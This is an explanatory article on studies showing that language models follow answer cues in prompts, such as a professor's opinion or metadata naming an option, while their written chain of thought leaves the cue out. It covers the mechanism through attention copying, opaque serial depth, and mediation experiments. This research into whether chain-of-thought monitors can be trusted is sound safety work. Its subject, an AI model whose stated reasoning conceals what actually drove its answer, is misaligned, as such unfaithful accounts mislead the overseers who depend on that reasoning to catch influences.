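# How a cue in the prompt can change a language model's answer without passing through its written reasoning

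## Cues, written reasoning and forward passes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out some reasoning before they answer a question. A remark in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in that reasoning. For example, a model reasons for a page about an exam question with options A to D and answers C. Someone then asks the same question in a new conversation and adds one line: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The model again writes a page about the subject matter, without mentioning a professor, but this time it answers B.

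The added line is a *cue*, which is text in the prompt that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. Many papers call it a hint. The page of text before the answer is the model's *chain of thought*, or written reasoning. *Cue-following* means switching from the answer the model gives without the cue to the option the cue names. Such cases matter to AI developers because they monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and can miss influences that the text leaves out. The cases also raise the question of what mechanism led the model from the professor's remark to answer B.

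### The paired test

Researchers find these cases by asking the same question twice, with and without the cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on twelve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The test used 498 questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random as the target. Each model answered the plain question first, then the question with a cue pointing to the target. Young counted the cue as effective only if the model switched from another answer to the target. Another language model read the reasoning for only those switches and judged whether it acknowledged the cue.

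A single pair of runs can mislead, though. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one may answer C on Monday and B on Tuesday with no cue in sight. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, deal with this by repetition, sampling chains of thought a thousand at a time for each version of a prompt. Call the share of runs that end at B $p_1$ with the cue and $p_0$ without it. Then

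$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of the B answers under the cue that the cue must have influenced, assuming that the model would get to B on its own no more often with the cue present than without it. Suppose B comes up in 60% of runs with the cue and 15% without. R is then 0.75. If only a third of the reasoning texts behind those B answers credit the cue, many influenced answers must have come with silent reasoning. Which ones, nobody can say from this test. Some of the B answers would have been B anyway, and they look the same as the rest.

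### How often models mention the cue

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the models' answers changed with these features, but their explanations did not mention the features.

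Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the figures that most later papers quote. Among answers that used the cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, averaged over several kinds of cue. In one example, Claude answers D, then switches to C after the experimenters insert fake metadata naming C, and its reasoning never mentions the metadata. The texts that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

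The 2026 figures are mostly higher and vary a great deal. Across 10,276 switches, Young's judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of cue mattered about as much as the model:

| What the cue told the model | Switches | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
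| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata tags list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek R1's acknowledgment rate was 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible changes to the hosted model and a looser standard of acknowledgment. People tend to quote this rate as a fact about a model, even though it differed widely between the two studies.

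The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young also scored the same switches with a pipeline that first searched the text for certain phrases and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of judges. For the professor cue, that pipeline found acknowledgment in 97.3% of switches, while the judge, which was instructed to assess whether the reasoning depended on the cue, found it in 53.9%. Much of the disagreement is presumably over texts that mention the professor but argue for B on other grounds. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final reply to the user. The cue appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. For the professor cue, the share with no mention in either place was 2.4%. So complete silence about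 a professor, as in the opening example, is rare in these twelve models, at least by keyword. The true rate of silence may be somewhat higher, because the keyword lists include words like "consistent" and "source" that also appear in ordinary reasoning.

Newer commercial models show the effect too. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on GPQA questions that each model could already answer correctly at least half the time. This filter matters because a model that cannot answer a question has little basis for rejecting a suggestion. The cue was a wrong answer inside a metadata tag, and all eleven models chose that answer more often with the tag than without it. The rate at which models chose it without acknowledging the tag in their reasoning, minus the no-cue rate, ranged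 from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so some of the omissions may come from the summary. How often a model followed the cue did not predict how often it failed to acknowledge it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often but ranked in the middle of the group for omitting it.

The effect also occurs outside exam questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave fifteen open-weight models contested questions along with signs of the user's leanings, such as emails or a browsing history. They counted only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer, not reasoning that merely mentioned the signs. All fifteen models stated such a decision less often when the signs came in the output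 of a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message.

### What the model does when it writes

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, neural networks that produce text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

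Part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part, *attention*, moves information between positions. From each hidden state the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, it compares the query there with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion:

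$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A large weight $w_{ts}$ means that position $t$ takes in a lot of what position $s$ holds, and this is all that "reading" an earlier position means in a transformer. A position can read earlier positions but never later ones. Each layer contains many such units in parallel, called *attention heads*, each with its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values.

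After the last layer the network converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model is about to write its answer letter, and the logits for A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 0. Ignoring all other tokens, C gets a probability of 64% and B gets 24%. If something adds 2 to the logit for B and leaves the others unchanged, B rises to 70% and C falls to 26%. C is still about seven times as likely as A.

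A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to next-token probabilities. The program around the network picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs another pass for the next one. No position can attend to later ones, so the keys and values at earlier positions never change, and the program stores and reuses them in each new pass.

The professor's sentence is part of that store. The network processes it once, along with the rest of the prompt, and its keys and values stay available at every layer while the model writes. Across Young's twelve models, the median chain of thought ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. The model therefore runs hundreds or thousands of forward passes between the cue and the answer, and in a standard transformer every one of them can attend to the cue directly. So can the pass at the *answer position*, where the model predicts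 its answer letter. The model doesn't need to copy the professor's opinion into its reasoning to retain access to it.

### What silence leaves open

A paired test with enough repetitions can show that the cue changed the model's answers, and reading the written reasoning can show that it left the cue out, but neither shows how the cue changed the answers. The model may have attended directly to the cue at the answer position. The cue may instead have changed the words of the reasoning, or changed the hidden states at those words while the words stayed the same. Reasoning that never mentions the cue is compatible with all three routes. Mentioning the cue doesn't identify the route either, because the model may also attend directly to the original cue at the answer position.

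Some findings appear to show how a cue reaches the answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small open models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was X, and sampled 200 to 500 runs for each question and source. They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that end at X. For questions where $p$ started between 10% and 90%, the average shift was roughly constant across starting values. The professor shifted answers the most, while the friend and the dog had smaller, nearly equal effects. The options other than X kept roughly the same proportions relative to one another.

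This is the pattern from the worked example, where something adds a fixed amount to one logit, but it does not establish that the cue does this at the answer position. Guo and colleagues counted final answers, each at the end of its own chain of thought, so a cue that shifted the reasoning toward X by a suitable amount could produce the same curve.

Asking the model about a cue does not help much either in determining whether the cue changed its answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested eleven models on more than 9,000 cases and found that they almost never mentioned cues unprompted but reported noticing them when asked directly. But the cue is still in the context when the question arrives, so the model can find it there whether or not it affected the earlier answer.

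It is not settled that omitting the cue makes the written reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the paired test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, even though any short account must leave out most of what a large network computes. On their tasks, many of the texts that failed this test passed other measures of faithfulness. If they are right, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue may still have helped produce the answer, and the cue may have acted through it.

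Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied cues that invoked an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitoring model correctly distinguished answers that the cue had changed from those it had not, although a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the network's internals, however, failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. Li and colleagues do not conclude that no such mechanism exists, and all seven methods could miss a computation spread over many attention heads and positions.

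## How a cue could reach the answer inside one forward pass

If a professor's remark in the prompt names B, a model can answer B without working through the question, because it only has to copy one token. Attention is good at copying, and the copying can happen within the forward pass that predicts the answer letter.

### Copying a letter

The earlier prompt included the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." After writing a page of reasoning and then the words "The answer is", the model computes probabilities for the next token.

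The B in the cue already has a key and a value at every layer. Above the lowest layers, these also reflect the surrounding words, for instance that someone has named this B as an answer. At the answer position, an attention head forms a query that matches such a key. Suppose the match gives the cue's B a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for all other positions. The head's output is then close to the value vector at that B. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes this kind of attention as "select-and-copy", since a weighted sum with one weight near one and the rest near zero is essentially a copy of one position's value. If that value encodes which letter is there, the head has copied "B" from the cue into the hidden state at the answer position.

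From there the letter needs no further processing. The last hidden state is a sum of what the layers have added, so the logit of option $i$ is a sum too. In the form that Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, use,

$$z_i = \frac{1}{r}\, u_i \cdot \sum_k h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the output of component $k$ (an attention head, or the part of a layer that works on each position separately), $u_i$ is the vector that the network uses to score token $i$, and $r$ is a normalizing factor. As long as $r$ barely changes, a head with output $h$ adds $u_B \cdot h / r$ to the logit of B, whatever the other components do.

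Take a question where the logits for A to D are 0, 0.5, 2 and 0, and let the copying head add 2 to B:

| Option | Logit without the push | Probability | Logit with the push | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9% | 0 | 5% |
| B | 0.5 | 15% | 2.5 | 56% |
| C | 2 | 67% | 2 | 34% |
| D | 0 | 9% | 0 | 5% |

C's logit led B's by 1.5, so any increase in B's logit above 1.5 makes B the most likely answer. The same increase has little effect when C's lead is large. If C's logit were 8, B's probability would rise only from 0.06% to 0.4%. Whether copying can change an answer therefore depends on how far ahead the other option is when the copying happens.

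Lieberum and colleagues found heads that copy answer letters in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, using ordinary exam questions with no cue. Just 45 components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects on the correct letter's logit. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final token to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) likewise reports that only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contributed noticeably to any answer letter. When the prompt contains a cue, the copying may require two kinds of heads in succession, which Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call readers and writers in *Many Biases, One Circuit*.

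The copying is easier to explain than why the head attends to one letter and not another. In Chinchilla, an earlier head moves information from the text of the correct option to the final token, and this shapes the queries of the correct-letter heads. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar order of events in two smaller models, which answered without written reasoning. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that make predictions from a hidden state. Right after the last option, the probes could identify the content of the option the model would choose, but they could identify its letter only close to the point where the model writes it. When the researchers shuffled the letters and left the contents in place, the early signal followed the content and the late signal followed the letter.

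A cue that names a letter could skip the first of these stages, because it supplies the letter without any content. This is an inference, since Wong and colleagues used no cues, but one result from Gupta and colleagues fits it. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, a cue that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. The model picked that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a cue. The disclaimer should have led any process that weighed the remark as evidence to discount it, but it would not stop an attention head from copying the letter.

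Attribution graphs, a popular tool introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), map the internal features behind one output token but miss the selection step. The paper's graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" back to the B in the list of options. It did not show how the model had picked 1945, because the method takes the attention weights as given.

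### Why the solution needs more steps than the cue

In a standard transformer, information can move to later positions and up through the layers, but never back down, so a result computed at layer 30 of one position is available to later positions only from layer 31 upward. A long calculation whose steps each need the previous result therefore runs out of layers. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as a token, which the next forward pass takes in at the first layer and can process through all its layers.

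Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and define *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no readable token. Operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen this chain. For example, adding four numbers takes two rounds, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. A forward pass can therefore perform a very large number of operations at modest depth.

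Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of dimension $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

For a model with 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096, one forward pass over a text of 8,192 tokens has a depth of $32 \times (48 + 13 + 17) = 2{,}496$. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32. Writing a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 such passes in sequence, for a total depth of about five million.

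Copying a letter from the prompt fits easily in one forward pass, because it takes one attention step plus whatever the layers below need to prepare the query and the key. A chemistry problem may not fit if the yield depends on the limiting reagent, which depends on two amounts, which depend on two masses. The model then has to write down some of the steps. So a model might need a page of text to work out that the correct answer is C, but no text to copy a cued B from the prompt.

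The argument concerns only what a network could do. The 2,496 steps are elementary operations like additions, and nobody knows how many of them a trained model uses for one step of a chemistry problem. Many exam questions also don't need a long calculation. To answer which enzyme breaks down lactose, a model can retrieve the fact in one forward pass about as easily as it can copy the cue, so serial depth gives no reason to expect one over the other.

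Gupta and colleagues found this kind of difference in Tulu-3-8B, an open model. They took questions that the model answers correctly without the cue and counted how often it switched to the wrong option that the cue named. Reasoning before answering cut that rate from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, where the model can recompute the result, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. This may be because written arithmetic favors the correct option too strongly for the cue to change the answer, while writing about a fact the model recalls only partly does not. The cue could also have biased the written reasoning itself, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

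The argument also depends on the architecture. In COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Each of these steps adds to the opaque depth. A *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times, falls between COCONUT and an ordinary transformer. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly among open models, none of which exceeds 17,000 by their count. They also discuss OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A difference of that size preserves the contrast between copying a letter and solving a long problem,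 but models with much deeper opaque computation could solve more of the problem silently as well.

### Three ways in

The answer position has two things to read: the stored keys and values of the prompt, and those of the written reasoning. Write $x$ for the prompt and $c$ for the words of the reasoning. The hidden states at the reasoning positions depend on both, so call them $g(x, c)$. The probability of answering B is then

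$$p_B = f\bigl(x,\; g(x, c)\bigr)$$

and the model has also chosen the words $c$ with the prompt in view. A cue changes $x$, and $x$ enters this process in three places.

In the *direct route*, the cue affects the answer through the first argument of $f$. The forward pass at the answer position reads the cue itself, as in the copying example. The reasoning plays no part, so it should look like reasoning from runs without the cue. It may be neutral, or it may support C even though the model then answers B.

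On the *text route*, the cue changes which words the model writes, and the words change the answer. Reasoning under the cue should then tilt toward B, even if it never mentions the professor. The tilt may be hard to spot in one text, because the model could leave out the step that would have established C rather than add an argument for B. Zaman and Srivastava found that silent reasoning written under a cue can lower the probability of the other options as well as raise that of the cued one. They suggest that in some of these cases the reasoning may have skipped an argument for the model's original answer. A cue can also make the model stop early. A chain of thought that ends after 800 tokens instead of 2,000 differs in its words, its hidden states and its amount of computation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, criticizes experiments on reasoning for tending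 to change all three at once.

The *hidden-state route* runs through $g$. The words stay the same, but the network computes their hidden states with the cue in context, and the answer position attends to those states. The states for a sentence such as "Option B involves a second enzyme" might encode some of the professor's opinion, even though no reader could find it in the words. Because the text would look as neutral as on the direct route, neutral text cannot show that the cue acted directly.

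The two routes can also combine. In the example above, the logit of C is 1.5 higher than that of B. Suppose the cue adds 0.8 to the logit of B directly and another 0.8 through the wording of the reasoning. Neither increase alone would make B the most likely answer, but together they add 1.6, which does. The switch depends on both routes, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

### Could states carry a cue that the words leave out?

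The hidden-state route sounds the least plausible of the three, but it remains possible as long as the professor's remark is in the context. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that tokens are the only thing a model carries from one forward pass to the next, because the stored keys and values contain nothing that the network couldn't recompute from the tokens. This is true of standard transformers, but those tokens include the prompt, so recomputing the states restores the remark's influence.

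*MEMENTO* (2026) offers evidence that the keys and values a model computes for a text can hold information that the text itself lacks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason in blocks, summarize each block and then continue without access to the block. Normally, the model kept the keys and values of each summary, which it had computed while the block was still visible. When the researchers recomputed them from the same summary text with the block hidden, accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics contest, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. This model had learned to rely on its summaries, so an ordinary model may store less in the keys and values of its reasoning. However, a cue amounts to a single letter, which is much less to store than a block of mathematics.

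In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as canceling an order only if its status is pending, and a status that settled the case. Li then changed the status and replaced the models' stored states piece by piece, without letting the models write any reasoning. Replacing only the states at the status field had almost no effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered −0.028 of the change in the decision, where 1 means all of it. Recomputing everything after the field recovered the full change, even though the later words were the same. Much of the effect came from a few positions, often punctuation and line breaks. Replacing the states at the eight most influential positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the change, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random positions.

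The result was different when an 8B model wrote out its reasoning first. Replacing the states at the field was then enough to change the decision, which suggests that the model read the field again while it wrote. The finding that the field had almost no effect also held less well for questions that only asked the model to look up a value almost word for word. A cue that names a letter is more like such a lookup than like a rule about orders.

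Li's result also affects how to define the direct route. Everything in the prompt after the professor's sentence, including the question if it comes later, may carry information about the cue by the time the model starts to write. If the model uses that information directly at the answer position, the effect still belongs to the direct route, because the cue has bypassed the reasoning. Someone who swapped only the states at the cue's tokens could find no effect and wrongly conclude there was no direct route.

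Hidden states can lead to a different answer from the one in the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites experiments in which Mehrafarin and colleagues moved hidden states from a chain of thought into another run. Some of these states led to the correct answer even though the chain they came from had ended in a wrong one.

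### When the choice comes before the final letter

A model often ends its reasoning with a sentence such as "So the answer is B" and then repeats the letter in its reply. By the time it writes the reply, B is probably so much more likely than the other options that nothing at the answer position will change the answer. The forward pass that determines the answer is the earlier one, which produced the B in the conclusion.

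The copying described above can happen in that pass too. For example, after the reasoning has argued for C and the model has written "So the answer is", an attention head can attend to the professor's B, and the model outputs B. By the definitions, this counts as the text route, because the cue changed a word of the reasoning and that word changed the answer. But the only word that changed is the answer itself, and the reasoning before it had no more effect on the answer than it would have had on the direct route.

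Zaman and Srivastava found traces of the cue inside the network even when the written reasoning never used words from it, such as "Stanford" or "professor". They converted the output of the attention layers at each position into scores for vocabulary tokens. Words from the cue often scored among the top five near the word "answer", both in the final prompt for an answer and where the reasoning stated its answer. They also appeared at words like "however" and at the start of numbered steps. The network had therefore taken in something from the cue at those points, though the method does not show whether this affected what came next.

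The researcher therefore has to decide where the reasoning ends. If the fixed text includes the sentence "So the answer is C", the model will almost certainly answer C, and the direct route will look weak. Cutting the text just before that sentence gives the cue a chance to act at the point where the model chooses its answer.

### What to hold fixed

The formula shows which experiments can separate the routes. Let $x$ be the prompt without the cue and $c$ a text that the model wrote under it, and let $x'$ and $c'$ be the prompt and text from a run with the cue. We compare each combination below with the plain run, $f(x, g(x, c))$.

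| Prompt at the answer position | Words | States at the reasoning positions | Combination | Route that can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | From the run without the cue | Recomputed with the cue in view | $f(x', g(x', c))$ | Direct and hidden-state together |
| With cue | From the run without the cue | Kept from the run without the cue | $f(x', g(x, c))$ | Direct |
| Without cue | From the run without the cue | Taken from a run with the cue | $f(x, g(x', c))$ | Hidden-state |
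| Without cue | Written under the cue | Recomputed without the cue | $f(x, g(x, c'))$ | Text |

The combination in the top row is the easiest to set up, because the researcher only has to paste the old reasoning under the new prompt and let the model answer. The network processes the pasted words like any others, so the cue affects its states at those words. Zaman and Srivastava define the direct effect this way, as the change in the probability of the cued option when the cue is present and the reasoning text stays the same. This definition suits their purpose, which is to separate the effect that goes through the written words from the effect that does not. But a large direct effect does not show that information moved straight from the cue to the answer position, because it could have passed through the network's states at the reasoning positions.

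To isolate the direct route, the researcher also has to keep the old keys and values at the reasoning positions, so that the cue can reach the answer position only from the prompt. This requires access to the network's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Adding the cue sentence to only one prompt also shifts the position of everything after it. The researcher can avoid this by putting a neutral sentence of the same length in the other prompt.

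Moving text in the opposite direction tests whether the cue acts through the written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) takes reasoning that a model wrote under a cue, places it under the same question without the cue, and samples new continuations. Because the cue is no longer in the context, it can influence the result only through the moved reasoning. If that reasoning includes a stated conclusion, however, the effect of a single answer letter will look like the effect of the whole text.

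Mixing prompts and states from different runs gives the network a combination that would never occur in normal use, such as a professor's remark followed by states that show no trace of it. The network's response may therefore reveal little about ordinary runs. Lieberum and colleagues list this as one possible reason why some heads in Chinchilla had a large direct effect on the answer but a much smaller total effect when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt.

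## Measuring the cue's effect with the written reasoning held fixed

A researcher who can feed a model any text can pair a prompt that contains the cue with reasoning the model wrote without it, or the reverse. *Causal mediation analysis* uses such mixed runs to split the cue's effect into a part that goes through the written reasoning and a part that bypasses it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally from 2001) defined the two parts for causes of any kind. One of its examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's direct effect is the change in recovery when patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is the change when they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

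With a cue, the written reasoning takes the place of the aspirin. As before, $x$ is the plain prompt, $x'$ is the prompt with the cue, and $c$ and $c'$ are the reasoning texts that the model writes under each. Let $p$ be the probability of the cued option at the answer position. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x', c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c') - p(x, c)$$

and the total effect is $p(x', c') - p(x, c)$. Pearl calls the first two *natural* effects, because they hold the intermediate step at the value it would have taken by itself. They are hard to measure in medicine, where a researcher would have to both treat and not treat the same patient. With a language model this is easy, since anyone with the weights can rerun the same question with any combination of prompt and text.

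Here is an invented example, with the probability of the cued option in each of the four combinations:

| | Reasoning from the plain run | Reasoning written under the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. They sum to 0.60, but the total effect is 0.70. The other 0.10 comes from an interaction between the cue and the reasoning:

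$$0.80 - 0.35 - 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.10$$

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula for this term, the "mediated interaction", which is how much the cue's direct effect changes when the reasoning changes. Adding the cue raises the probability by 0.25 with the reasoning from the plain run and by 0.35 with the reasoning from the run with the cue. The direct route therefore accounts for 36% or 50% of the total effect, depending on which run's reasoning the researcher uses.

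The cue and the reasoning can show an interaction in probabilities even if they don't reinforce each other inside the network. In the example, the cue alone multiplies the odds of the cued option by 4.8, the reasoning alone multiplies them by 7.4, and both together multiply them by 36, very close to the product of the two. The effects therefore add almost exactly on a log-odds scale, and the extra 0.10 appears only when log-odds are converted to probabilities.

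Interaction can also hide an effect completely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug helps only if the patient takes aspirin. Neither the drug nor the aspirin helps this patient alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works. A cue could act like this if it led the model to write reasoning that didn't settle on an answer, and could change the answer only when the reasoning hadn't settled on one.

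In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied this method to written reasoning, but they changed the question instead of adding a cue. For example, they changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to a question about Neptune. On math problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points when it received the original problem with reasoning for an altered one, and by only 1 point when it received the altered problem with the original reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 and 30 points, respectively. GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps as wrong and wrote correct ones, so its low indirect effect partly reflects its own added reasoning. Changing the question also changes the right answer, so a large direct effect can simply mean that the model read the question. A large direct effect is harder to justify when it comes from a cue, because a cue gives no valid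 evidence.

### Three cues and five models

Zaman and Srivastava published the main application of this method to cues in December 2025. They tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on three sets of questions. OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy contain multiple-choice school science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They then tested the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B and a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA.

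They used three kinds of cue. The first was the Stanford professor's opinion, and the second was metadata in XML tags that named an answer. For the third, they put worked examples before the question, marked the right answer to each with black squares, and marked one option of the real question the same way. The cue pointed to a random option that the model had not chosen on the plain prompt, so it was sometimes correct. In one example, a model decided that fossilized wood in Arizona was evidence of an ancient desert, but switched to "forest" after the professor suggested it.

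The cues differed greatly in strength. The metadata changed Gemma's answers to 488 of 500 OpenbookQA questions but Llama-3.2-3B's answers to only 36. The black squares changed between 6 and 65 answers per model. For the mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava appear to have kept only reasoning that contained no words from the cue.

With the professor cue, reasoning that never mentioned the professor still changed the probability of the cued option when the model read it under the plain prompt. This indirect effect appeared in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. Gemma's direct effect was significantly larger than its indirect effect on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. Llama-3-8B showed the opposite on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, although this may rest on few questions, because most of its silent switches came with empty reasoning. In many other cases the two effects were similar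 in size. Llama-3.3-70B also had a clear indirect effect on both of its question sets, as did Qwen on StrategyQA. On OpenbookQA, all of Qwen's reasoning contained words from the cue, which left nothing to analyze.

The results were clearer for the other two cues. Direct effects were mostly larger with metadata, and indirect effects were mostly larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava explain this by how openly the cue gives the answer. Metadata states the answer outright, so the written reasoning can have little influence on it, while reasoning has a larger role when the cue is a pattern of squares. The results also fit the copying account, since the metadata contains a letter that an attention head can copy directly.

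Qwen had negative indirect effects under the metadata cue on both sets of questions. When the researchers removed the metadata from the prompt, the reasoning Qwen had written with it present made the cued option less likely than its ordinary reasoning did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that in reasoning models the written reasoning may work against such a cue. Where Qwen followed the metadata anyway, the cue must have outweighed the effect of the reasoning. The negative effect can't be very large, however, because Qwen's ordinary reasoning had already led it to a different answer, so the probability of the cued option was already low and couldn't fall much further.

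Zaman and Srivastava's evidence that silent reasoning can suppress the other options comes from the summed probability of those options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often on this measure than on the probability of the cued option. But the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so if the other options lose more than the cued option gains, the difference must go to tokens that are not answer letters. A gap between the two measures may therefore reflect the format of the answer as much as the argument for it.

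### What the two effects include

The indirect effect is the cleaner of the two measures because the cue is gone from the prompt and can act only through the written reasoning. Its size is harder to interpret. Only questions where the cue pointed away from the model's uncued answer were used, so the reasoning written without the cue led to a different option. Almost any change to the prompt would alter that reasoning somewhat, and some of the altered versions would lead to the cued option by chance. If adding a sentence about the weather did this for 5% of questions, it would show an indirect effect of about 0.05 without suggesting any answer. Zaman and Srivastava's comparison has no such neutral sentence, so their small positive effects are weaker evidence than the confidence intervals imply. The contrast between metadata and black squares is safer, since the chance effect should be roughly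 similar for both.

It is also unclear whether the fixed texts included their stated conclusions. The published examples of reasoning end with sentences such as "So, the answer is: (B) No", and the method description includes no step for removing them. If these sentences stayed in, they would inflate the indirect effect and reduce the direct one, which would make Gemma's large direct effects more impressive.

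Measuring the direct effect also requires an unnatural pairing of the professor's remark with reasoning that the model wrote without seeing it. The model may treat the remark as irrelevant because the reasoning doesn't mention it, in which case the measurement would again understate the direct effect.

Models seem unlikely to notice the swap and treat it as a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning texts they gave to four large open models and asked the models which ones had changed. Without a warning that the text might have been edited, the models performed at chance. With the warning, they did only modestly better than chance, even when the whole text came from a different model. But the study tested whether models could report edits, and a mismatch between prompt and reasoning could shift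 an answer's probability even if the model couldn't report the mismatch.

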